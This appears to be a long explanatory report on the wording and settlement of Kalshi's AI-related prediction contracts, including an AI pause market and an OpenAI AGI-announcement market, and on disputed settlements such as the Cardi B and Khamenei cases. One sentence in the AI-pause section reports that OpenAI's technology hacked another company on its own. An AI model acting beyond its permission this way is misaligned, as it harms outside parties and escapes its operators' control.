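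The two clauses also cover different companies. A release by Ive or his design firm, LoveFrom, fits the Underlying, but the Payout Criterion mentions only announcements by OpenAI and its hardware unit, io. If LoveFrom alone presented the device, a literal reader could say the required announcement had not happened.

The prices of the different categories need not add up to $1. If the device combines glasses and earbuds, both strikes "may" pay, and if there is no device, none do. A 40-cent price on earbuds therefore does not mean that the other categories' prices total 60 cents.

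### How small a pause would count

An open letter in March 2023 made the idea of an AI pause widely known. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Kalshi's AIPAUSE contract requires much less. It pays Yes if any one of xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind has paused development or training "on any model", or "any other AI research", for safety reasons.

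The contract sets no minimum length or size for a pause. If Anthropic's researchers stopped training a small experimental model for an afternoon because a safety monitor had failed, and the company mentioned this in a technical report, the contract's wording would cover it. The wording would also cover a decision by OpenAI to suspend one research project while it reviewed the risks. AI companies publish long safety reports about their models, and one could easily mention a pause like these.

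"Safety reasons" is also undefined. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reports that OpenAI's technology hacked another company on its own in July 2026. Halting the model's development for a week after such an incident would probably count, even if OpenAI called it a security measure. Delaying the model's launch while continuing to train it would not count, because AIPAUSE covers development and research but not release.

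A high price on AIPAUSE would therefore be weak evidence that traders expect the industry to slow down. Kalshi might refuse to pay out on a trivial pause, but to do so it would have to add a requirement that is not in its terms.

The list of companies is also out of date. DeepMind merged with another Google research group in 2023 to form Google DeepMind, and xAI became part of SpaceX in early 2026. AIPAUSE has no clause on successors, although OAIHARDWARE has one for io. If SpaceX paused work that xAI used to do, most people would say that xAI had paused, but the announcement might come from SpaceX, which is not a Source Agency. Kalshi would then need a report in The New York Times or a broad reading of "xAI" to count the pause. A merger can also widen what could count, since work that a parent company moves into one of the four laboratories becomes research that the laboratory could pause.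 A pause at Meta would not count because Meta is not on the list.

### Why the AGI market pays on an announcement

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can do. The CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024) lists a certified Kalshi contract, dated 5 January 2024, called "Will OpenAI claim to have achieved AGI by date?". Solflare now shows traders the title *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, but the market still pays Yes if OpenAI "announces that they have attained AGI" by the deadline, with OpenAI as the source. The rule does not define AGI.

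An exchange has a good reason to avoid testing for AGI itself. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, reported that people still disagree about what the term means and that researchers are still proposing new ways to measure it. If Kalshi chose one definition, it would have to judge an AI system against it while traders with money at stake argued for others. Kalshi can much more easily check whether OpenAI has made an announcement.

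Kalshi has listed a contract on a capability test, but only where someone else had agreed to run the test. *Will Ray Kurzweil win his prediction* (2024) concerns a wager between the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor on whether a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. In that test, a judge holds text conversations with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. The two men had already set up a procedure for deciding the wager. The contract's Source Agency is the Long Bets Foundation, which administers the wager, so Kalshi only has to find out who won.

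Even a precise test can lead to disputes. In August 2026 Nvidia reported a score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3, which puts AI systems into unfamiliar games without telling them the rules or the goal. According to *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, Nvidia had used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.16% on its own. Nvidia added a lasting memory and a program that redirected the model when it got stuck. François Chollet, who created the test, objected within hours that Nvidia had solved only the public demonstration games, not the benchmark itself. A contract on a perfect score would have needed to specify which games counted and whether the extra software was allowed.

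The announcement rule has its own drawbacks. OpenAI could build AGI without announcing it, perhaps to avoid regulation or keep an advantage over competitors, and the contract would settle at No. OpenAI could also announce AGI under a weak definition, which would settle the contract at Yes.

### Statements about AGI in 2026

Several statements made in 2026 came close to the wording of the contract.

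Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the plainest claims that AGI had been achieved. In March, the podcast host Lex Fridman asked him when AI would be able to start, grow and run a successful technology company. Huang answered, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI" (Keegan, *Jensen Huang*), then qualified the claim by pointing out that Fridman had been talking about a $1 billion company. On an earnings call in August, he limited the claim to "many tasks", in 新智元's Chinese rendering. On 6 September he wrote on X that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, had achieved AGI (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*).

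Jensen Huang's claim that AGI has arrived should not affect Kalshi's market, because he does not speak for OpenAI. Nvidia sells OpenAI chips for training its models and has an interest in the claim, as the AI critic Gary Marcus pointed out. OpenAI had not confirmed the claim by the next day, according to Talk 650 KSTE's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived* (2026).

OpenAI's own statement is harder to dismiss, but the better reading is still No. When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it said that the model marked the beginning of the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). A Yes holder could argue that an AGI era can't begin without AGI. But the phrase describes a period rather than anything OpenAI has attained, and a company that wanted to announce AGI could have done so plainly.

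Altman's claim in July that the AI "singularity" had arrived raises a similar question. The word usually refers to a point at which AI advances too fast for people to follow or control, which seems to imply that AGI already exists. But Kalshi's rule requires an announcement about AGI, not just a claim that implies it.

If Altman said in an interview that OpenAI had achieved AGI, the outcome would depend on whether he was speaking for the company. He usually is when he talks about its products, and most people would take such a remark as OpenAI's position. But the AGI rule mentions only OpenAI, whereas OAIHARDWARE lists both OpenAI and Altman as Source Agencies, so Kalshi has named them separately when it wanted to include both. A confirmation on OpenAI's website would settle the matter, but if the company corrected him the next day, Kalshi would have to review a disputed interpretation.

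Polymarket's rule is clearer on this point. As reproduced in ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026), it covers an announcement by OpenAI "or an official representative of the company", which would include Altman. It also allows a consensus of credible reporting as evidence. ClearMarket, a site that grades the clarity of market rules, gave the rule a C, partly because it has several sources and no way to resolve a conflict between them. Like Kalshi's rule, it does not define AGI, so both markets would pay out on a weak claim.

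### The Microsoft clause

For several years, Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, so an announcement of AGI could have done Microsoft serious harm. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the changes in the clause's terms.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is hard to apply in a commercial contract. OpenAI and Microsoft later agreed on a financial test, according to documents reported in December 2024, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies added a requirement that an independent panel of experts verify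 any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

The panel made the clause stricter than Kalshi's rule. If OpenAI had declared AGI and the experts had disagreed, Microsoft would have kept its rights, but a Kalshi trader holding Yes contracts would still have had a strong claim to a payout.

On 27 April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms under which OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause had ended. If he is right, OpenAI has lost one reason to declare AGI, because doing so would no longer free it from Microsoft. But it can also make the claim without starting a contractual dispute or facing a panel, which probably makes a casual or promotional announcement more likely.

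OpenAI may have a new reason to claim it has reached AGI. 新智元 reported in August that Altman had given the end of 2026 as his date for AGI. It argued that OpenAI needed to reach it before a stock market listing planned for 2027. An end-of-2026 date would fall just inside the deadline of Kalshi's "before 2027" strike. But a company about to sell shares has to be careful what it tells investors, which favours looser phrases such as "AGI era".

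### Other definitions a contract could use

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It tests ten areas, including mathematics, reasoning and long-term memory, each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%.

Kalshi could list strikes on such a score at 80%, 90% or 100%, much as AISPIKE uses thresholds on the Arena leaderboard. Traders would learn more from those prices than from the price of a contract on an announcement. But Kalshi would need someone to test each new model promptly and to keep the tests fixed while contracts were open. It would also have to choose the threshold for AGI carefully, because a model that could not store any new long-term memories could still score 90%.

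Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, drew up a list of ten tasks instead. Roytburg mentions writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay, laughing at the right moments in a film and mastering a new video game within hours. The video game task would be fairly easy to turn into a contract by naming a game and a time limit, but Kalshi would need a jury to judge the screenplay.

A contract could also settle on AGI's effect on the economy. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that AGI should affect real interest rates, which are interest rates minus inflation. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of economic growth raises real rates by about one point. The US Treasury sells inflation-protected bonds whose yields are public, so a contract on those yields would have an excellent settlement source. But it would be a poor measure of AGI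 alone, because real rates also respond to government borrowing, monetary policy and much else. Real rates had already risen by three to four points since 2021, and Halperin attributed only part of that rise to spending on AI infrastructure.

### What the AGI prices estimate

Solflare shows these prices for Kalshi's market, without a date:

| OpenAI announces AGI | Price of Yes |
|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 15% |
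| Before 2028 | 26% |
| Before 2030 | 44% |

Each row includes the ones above it, so the prices imply an 11% chance of a first announcement in 2027 and an 18% chance in 2028 or 2029. If OpenAI has made no announcement by the end of 2026, the chance is about 13% a year from 2027 through 2029, so traders do not seem to have favored any one of those years.

The dated prices are from before Altman's remark about the singularity and the launch of Astra. The Information reported, probably in December 2025, that prices on Kalshi and Polymarket implied an 11% to 15% chance of OpenAI announcing AGI in the following year. Polymarket's price was 12% on 3 June 2026, according to ClearMarket. With 211 days left in the year, that corresponds to a yearly rate of about 20%, so traders thought an announcement more likely in any given month than they had earlier.

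That price reflected little trading, only about $78,000 in total on the Polymarket contract by June. The 2025 edition, with the same wording, drew about $358,000 from 1,000 traders, and its last recorded trades priced Yes at a tenth of a cent, according to Struct, a site that displays Polymarket data. By comparison, The Information put one week's bets on OpenAI's latest model at nearly $10 million.

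All these prices estimate the chance that OpenAI will say it has AGI. The Information also reported that traders on Manifold, a play-money site, gave AGI an even chance of arriving before 2036. Kalshi's 44% for an announcement before 2030 is nearly as high, although it covers only one company and ends six years earlier. The two groups of traders may disagree, or the prices may come from different months. A simpler possible explanation is that many Kalshi traders expect OpenAI to announce AGI before most people would agree that it exists.

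## How unclear outcomes are settled

If OpenAI made an ambiguous statement about AGI, Kalshi would decide whether the contract paid out, and traders could not appeal. Most contracts don't require such a judgment, because it is clear that a company has released a model or that the deadline has passed.

### From the event to the payment

Rule 7.2 of Kalshi's Rulebook allows the exchange to expire a contract before its deadline once the event has happened. Kalshi then checks the source and pays the winners as usual, unless it opens a review. In one filed contract, Kalshi also reserved the right to expire the market early if the source announced that it would not publish the data, or to wait if the data were late.

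Early expiration matters when a company withdraws a model soon after launch. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended access three days later under a US government directive, according to the market rules in Struct's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by June 17*. A Kalshi contract on the model's release would probably have expired early and paid Yes holders before the suspension.

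Kalshi's markets team makes the routine decisions. Traders can press a "Request to Settle" button, but this is only a suggestion. One employee enters the outcome and a second determines it independently, according to The Paypers' *Kalshi develops AI agent to test prediction market contracts*.

The team sometimes makes mistakes. In January 2026, Kalshi incorrectly settled several markets on how many games American football teams would win. Traders who had correctly bet that the San Francisco 49ers would win more than 10.5 games got back only their stakes. A Kalshi moderator said staff had "erroneously determined early" the results. *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* (Shepstone, 2026) recounts that Kalshi paid the full $1 per contract after a journalist's coverage drew more than a million views.

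### Reviews and split payouts

Three rules cover the harder cases. The numbers are from the January 2025 Rulebook, which Kalshi has since amended.

| Rule | When it applies | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3(b) | Kalshi cannot determine whether the outcome meets the Payout Criterion | Kalshi divides the $1 between Yes and No holders |
| 7.1 | Kalshi chooses to review an outcome before settlement | The Outcome Review Committee decides the outcome within 24 hours |
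| 7.2 | The source disappears or changes, the data are late, or the event comes early | Kalshi names a new source or moves expiration |

Only Kalshi can open a review under Rule 7.1. The Outcome Review Committee is a committee of Kalshi's board, and its decisions are final. An earlier edition of the Rulebook exempted the committee from the general rule that the board's view prevails over a committee's (Kalshi, 2024). Kalshi's chief executive chairs the board, and at least 35% of the directors must have no material relationship with the company.

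Kalshi's *Position Accountability and Other Rulebook Changes* (2024), filed in November, introduced the split payout. Kalshi had certified the GPT-4.5 contract that January, before the rule existed. Under Rule 6.3(b), Kalshi may pay each side the last traded price. If there is no such price, or Kalshi considers it unfair, the committee chooses a different split.

The last price can be a poor basis for settlement in a market with little trading. Suppose a trader holds 10,000 Yes contracts and the last price is 40 cents. If a small purchase raises the price to 50 cents just before a pause, the trader's payout rises by $1,000. The Rulebook bans trades meant to create a false price, and Kalshi can reject the last price as unfair, but Kalshi would have to notice the problem first.

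Under Rule 7.2, Kalshi can replace a Source Agency after trading has started if the agency becomes unavailable or changes significantly. It could therefore deal with the outdated name in its leaderboard contracts by designating Arena in place of LMSYS and announcing the change on its website. The new source must be "objective and verifiable".

Traders can ask Kalshi to review a trade, but not an outcome. They must ask within 15 minutes of the trade and before the contract expires. Kalshi estimates the fair price at that moment and lets the trade stand if the actual price was within 20 cents of it. Kalshi (2025) amended this rule to require a $10,000 payment with each request. It returns the payment only if it cancels or adjusts the trade because of a fault in its platform.

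### Which version of the rules binds

A trader may see a short summary on a website, the full terms filed with the CFTC, and a clarification that Kalshi posts later. The summary can omit an important detail. For example, Solflare's *Best AI in Jun 2026?* gives the date and the tie-breaks for a leaderboard market but not the hour when Kalshi will check the ranking.

The terms filed with the CFTC should prevail over a summary on Kalshi's website. In August 2025, the website listed the San Francisco Unified School District as the source for a market on the 49ers' points total. Kalshi called this a "frontend display issue" and corrected it. The filed contract had never contained the mistake.

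Clarifications have more force than summaries because Kalshi's definition of "Rules" includes its interpretations and notices, and members agree to follow the Rules as amended. A clarification that explains an unclear word is therefore probably binding, but one that contradicts the filed terms would be easier to challenge because Kalshi is supposed to file changes to a contract's terms with the CFTC.

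### Cardi B at the Super Bowl

The best-known split payout came after the Super Bowl halftime show on 8 February 2026. Traders had exchanged more than $47.3 million in Kalshi's market on who would perform, across all the possible performers. The rapper Cardi B danced on stage during Bad Bunny's set and seemed to mouth the lyrics, but she had no microphone and nobody could hear her sing.

Kalshi's filed terms excluded "dancing or appearing on stage without singing/playing instruments", according to the law firm Steptoe. That wording was fairly clear, but viewers could not tell whether the performer was singing along. Kalshi paused trading, declared the outcome ambiguous and settled at the last price before the pause, $0.26 for Yes and $0.74 for No. Reports from 2026 cite the rule Kalshi applied as 6.3(c), so its number has changed.

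A trader who had bought 100 Yes contracts at $0.60 would have fared as follows, before fees:

| Ruling | Payout | Gain or loss on the $60 paid |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | $100 | $40 gain |
| Last price | $26 | $34 loss |
| No | $0 | $60 loss |

The trader on the other side, who bought No at $0.40, would have received $74 and gained $34. Someone who had bought Yes at $0.10 would also have made money. Steptoe's example, in which $20 worth of No contracts returns $14.80, is correct only for 20 contracts, because the payout depends on the number of contracts, not their cost.

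Kalshi paid out the whole dollar behind each pair of contracts, but this was not a true refund, which would have given the trader in the example $60 instead of $26. Press reports nevertheless gave the impression that Kalshi had refunded everyone. Cohen (2026), in *Prop bet chaos as Kalshi calls Cardi B’s Super Bowl cameo*, wrote that Kalshi "returned all the money to its users", and Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026) described the result as essentially refunds. Neither report mentions any repayment of individual losses.

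One Yes holder complained to the CFTC that the settlement violated the Commodity Exchange Act, and asked for $3,700. That equals the unpaid 74 cents per contract on 5,000 Yes contracts, so the trader may have been asking for the full payout. The CFTC's new chairman, Michael Selig, distanced the agency from the dispute by pointing out that exchanges write their own rulebooks.

### How Polymarket decides

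Polymarket resolved its own Cardi B contract to Yes and paid $1 after some users disputed the outcome. Its rules relied partly on a "consensus of credible reporting", and most major news outlets had described her as a performer.

Kalshi and Polymarket also differ in who decides the outcome. On Polymarket's international platform, anyone can propose an outcome by putting up a $750 bond. If nobody objects within two hours, the market settles on that outcome. A first objection restarts the process, and a second sends the question to a vote among holders of UMA, a cryptocurrency token. The vote takes two to four days, and voters can lose tokens for siding with the minority. About 98.5% of markets settle without a vote. On Polymarket's US platform, a markets team decides, in much the same way as at Kalshi.

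Polymarket lets traders challenge an outcome, but whoever owns the most UMA tokens can decide the resulting vote. In March 2025, one holder controlled an estimated 25% of the vote on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with President Trump. The market resolved to Yes although neither government had confirmed a deal, and Polymarket gave no refunds. Shepstone estimated in 2026 that a majority of UMA tokens would cost about $22 million, while traders had about $330 million on Polymarket. Polymarket's staff also influence votes by issuing clarifications, which UMA voters have reportedly never overturned.

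### The Khamenei market

Later in February, Kalshi faced a larger dispute over a contract whose terms did address what had happened. Traders were betting on whether Ali Khamenei would be out of office as Iran's supreme leader by a certain date. When reports of his death appeared on 28 February, many expected the contract to settle as Yes. But under an exception in the filed terms, if a leader left office "solely because they have died", the contract settled at the last price before the death.

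Breen's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* reports a trading volume of $21.7 million, while Particle.news' *Prediction Markets Face Crackdown After Iran Bets* reports about $55 million. The higher figure may include contracts with other deadlines.

Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, replied to angry traders that the exception had been in the published rules from the start. Unlike in the Cardi B case, Kalshi reimbursed fees and net losses, about $2.2 million in total. Mansour wrote that "No trader lost money on this market". Some traders posted records that they said showed losses, and a Kalshi employee answered that the repayments appeared as separate credits. Others complained that Kalshi had kept the market open too long after the first rumours. Traders filed a proposed class action alleging that Kalshi had not disclosed the exception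 clearly enough.

On 2 March, Kalshi filed Rule 6.3(e), a general rule for contracts about a person who dies. According to PredictionDesk's *Kalshi puts death in the fine print*, the rule took effect on 17 March and lets Kalshi use the price from before traders knew of the circumstances that led to the death. The rule could apply to a market on whether Sam Altman will remain OpenAI's chief executive, but not to one on an ordinary model release.

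### Disputes over a single word

On some Kalshi markets, traders bet on whether someone will say a particular word. Bloomberg Law's *Prediction Markets Face a Growing Problem With Language Rules* (2026) describes a bet on whether the announcer would say "turf" during an American football game on 27 December 2025. When he described a tackle with the words "wraps him up and turfs him!", the price of Yes immediately surged from 25%. Traders could disagree about whether "turfs" was a different word or only another form of "turf".

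Kalshi ran a market on whether a Netflix executive would say "Warner Bros." during an earnings call in January 2026. The executive said "Warner Brothers", and Kalshi settled the market at No. Most listeners would consider these the same name, since "Bros." is just the written abbreviation of "Brothers". This strict ruling suggests that Kalshi might not overlook a small difference in a model's name when it settles an AI market.

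### Disputes over technology markets

Publicized disputes over Kalshi's AI and technology markets are rare. Shepstone lists five Kalshi disputes from 2025 and 2026, and none concerns a model launch or a leaderboard. The closest documented case is the March 2024 tie on Chatbot Arena, after which Kalshi clarified its rules. These markets are small compared with those on the Super Bowl, so fewer people have a reason to complain. A leaderboard also shows one ranking at a given hour, which leaves less room for dispute than a stage performance.

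But the wording that caused trouble elsewhere has close counterparts in the technology contracts:

| Dispute | What was unclear | Similar problem in a technology contract |
|---|---|---|
| Cardi B | Whether a partial appearance was a performance | Whether a launch for 50 chosen customers is a public release |
| "Turf" | Whether a related form of a word counted | Whether "AGI era" amounts to an announcement of AGI |
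| "Warner Bros." | Whether another version of a name counted | Whether "Orion" and GPT-4.5 are the same model |
| 49ers' points total | Which source the market used | Whether "LMSYS" means today's Arena |

A split payout would be particularly awkward for a contract on AGI. If OpenAI made an ambiguous announcement, the price would quickly reflect guesses about how Kalshi would rule. Kalshi could then declare the outcome unclear and use that price to divide the money.

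### Harrison

Kalshi now uses Harrison, an AI system built on Anthropic's Claude, to help find such problems before trading starts. Kalshi co-founder Luana Lopes Lara described it in a Bloomberg interview on 15 June 2026, which PYMNTS's *Kalshi Creates AI Agent to Smooth Prediction Market Contracts* summarizes. Kalshi had earlier recruited debate graduates from Yale to look for flaws in its contracts.

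Harrison tests draft wording, suggests changes and recommends one of more than 500 templates for a new market. One employee fills in the template and another checks it. The market opens one or two hours later, and Kalshi offers a bounty to users who find a flaw before then.

Harrison has a smaller role in settlement, where it checks whether the two employees' answers match each other and its own. Difficult cases, such as the meaning of a Supreme Court ruling, go to further review, which can include Kalshi's chief regulatory officer. So people still decide the outcome, although an employee who sees Harrison's answer first may be inclined to accept it.

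This creates a possible conflict of interest when a market concerns Anthropic. In the June market on the best AI, Solflare showed Claude as the favourite at 90%, and a system built on Claude may have checked the result. There is no evidence that Harrison has favoured Anthropic, and it would have little opportunity to do so when the answer is a number on a leaderboard. The risk is greater for a contract like AIPAUSE, where someone has to judge whether Anthropic stopped a project for "safety reasons". Kalshi could reduce the risk by having people or another company's model check markets about Anthropic instead.

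### Should an exchange judge its own contracts?

In a complaint against Kalshi, the Massachusetts attorney general objected that the company "writes the rules for the contract, determines the basis for settlement" and keeps the whole process within its own corporate structure. Shepstone makes a similar criticism and adds that Kalshi has tended to correct mistakes only under public pressure. Kalshi stood by its decision in a disputed market on how many people watched the Oscars, and traders said they could do little except complain on Discord, a chat service.

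Kalshi has mostly defended itself by pointing to its published rules, as Mansour did after Khamenei's death. In its filing on the death rule, Kalshi acknowledged that traders disagreed about how it had settled such markets but said they consistently wanted clearer written guidance. It has set up an independent advisory committee as part of its market surveillance and appointed a head of enforcement. Because traders bet against one another, Kalshi does not ordinarily gain from choosing Yes over No.

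That last point counters the suspicion that Kalshi rules for its own profit, but it doesn't address the complaint about mistakes. A company can be neutral between two traders and still be reluctant to admit that it misread its own contract. The Rulebook has a chapter on arbitration, but it also makes the Outcome Review Committee's decisions final. For large markets, an appeal to an outside body, with published reasons, would address the complaint more directly than another internal committee.

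The CFTC can overrule Kalshi in some circumstances. In July 2026 Kalshi adopted an emergency rule to force the liquidation of certain trades involving Michigan residents. The CFTC's *Order Staying Emergency Rule Filed by KalshiEX LLC* (2026) suspended the rule and directed Kalshi to fulfil the open trades. But that order protected existing trades from cancellation, whereas a trader who thinks Kalshi has misjudged a model release would be asking the agency to overturn Kalshi's decision about the outcome.
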